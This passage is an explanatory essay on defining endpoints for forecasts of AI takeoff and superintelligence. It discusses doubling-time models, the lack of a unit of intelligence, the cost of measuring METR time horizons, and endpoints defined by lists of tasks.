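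Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The model behind *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AI's judgement about which experiments to run were the only thing improving. Doublings still got faster in 38% of its simulations. (These are doublings of how much AI speeds up research, and ability may not grow at the same rate.)

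The AI Futures Project's full model also included growth in computing power, so slower doublings did not always mean a slow takeoff. Lifland's own estimate was a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to artificial superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three. That left a 40% chance of a longer takeoff, in which the choice of endpoint could easily matter more than anything else in the definition.

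This uncertainty is a good reason to publish dates for two endpoints. A forecaster who predicts only "superintelligence by 2035" could be expecting a slow takeoff to a nearby endpoint or a fast takeoff to a remote one. Separate dates for reaching twice the starting level and a thousand times the starting level would show which of these the forecaster expects.

### The missing unit

The example assumes that "twice the starting level" means something. Thorstad wrote that a singularity hypothesis has to include a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity in the version he criticised is general intelligence, but psychologists have no scale on which one mind is ten times as intelligent as another.

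A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 6* showed that how much smarter a more powerful computer seems depends on the task. A computer with twice the power can calculate twice as many square roots in the same time, so it might count as twice as smart. But doubling the power might extend its weather forecasts by only a fixed number of days, which would make it smarter by a constant amount. The figures below are invented.

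| Year | Computing power | Square roots per second | Days of accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 million | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 million | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 million | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 billion | 15 |

Suppose that after ten years a machine is a thousand times as good at square roots and three times as good at forecasting. Its progress would look explosive on the first measure and steady on the second. Chalmers conceded that his own argument has this rescaling problem.

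Changing the scale cannot remove every kind of explosion. If each doubling took 0.71 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. The forecast gains a day with each doubling, so it would go to infinity at the same moment as the square roots. A measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, would hide this by levelling off near 100. But physical limits would end any real explosion long before infinity, so the choice of scale can still determine whether a graph of actual progress looks explosive.

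Forecasters can avoid the problem of units by defining the endpoint as something that machines do, because the scale used to measure ability doesn't affect when events happen. Suppose a machine first designs a working fusion reactor in 2033, and machines first design a better one without human help in 2034. Those dates are the same whether forecasters plot ability on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

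### Whether anyone could observe a remote endpoint

The further the endpoint is above human ability, the harder it may be for people to tell when machines have reached it. Aguirre wrote in Keep the Future Human that superintelligence is unpredictable by definition, because it can do what no collection of humans can. But people can often recognise a result they could not have predicted or produced. A mathematician can check a proof she would never have found, and a doctor who doesn't understand how a drug works can still see that patients have recovered.

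It is harder to measure how far above people a machine is. METR's time horizon, for example, depends on timing skilled people at each task. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo expected this timing to become exponentially more expensive as tasks get longer. He worried that METR would have practically given up by 2027, and that it might then be impossible to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or accelerating towards infinity.

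At $100 an hour, paying a person to attempt a task once costs $4,000 if it takes a working week and $200,000 if it takes a year of 2,000 hours. Nobody could complete a task that takes a person a hundred years. Kokotajlo believed that the people who did METR's longer tasks were more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which would make the human standard uneven even within the range that METR can measure.

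Organisations are a better comparison at that scale, since they already do work that would take one person centuries. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This describes a starting threshold. No company is likely to dismiss all its technical staff to test it, but one could have its AI systems run one part of its research alone for a few months.

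Forecasters can also define the endpoint by listing tasks that no present institution can do. A list drawn up in 2026 might require AI to solve, within a year, most of a hundred open problems that specialists in different sciences had expected to remain unsolved for at least twenty years. It might also require AI to design a new processor and all its software in a week, with proofs of correctness that a computer could check. Observers could confirm both results without agreeing on a unit of intelligence, and better tools for human researchers would not change the standard.

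The tasks need careful selection. In 1940 no institution could calculate a million digits of pi, but a computer that can do this is not superintelligent. A narrow program could master a single impressive task, as happened with chess, so the list has to cover many unrelated fields, and the forecaster has to publish it before anyone can build systems for it. Tasks that depend on construction or clinical trials would also measure how quickly people can build factories and recruit patients. A machine might be able to design a hundred effective drugs in a month, but the trials might then take ten years.

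Two forecasters could still write lists of very different difficulty, so the distance between human level and the endpoint remains partly a choice. But readers could see which list was harder, which they cannot do with two uses of the word "superintelligence". If a forecaster published an easier list and a harder one together, the time between their completion would also be evidence about the takeoff. A gap of a few months would suggest very fast progress, while a gap of decades would count strongly against an explosion.
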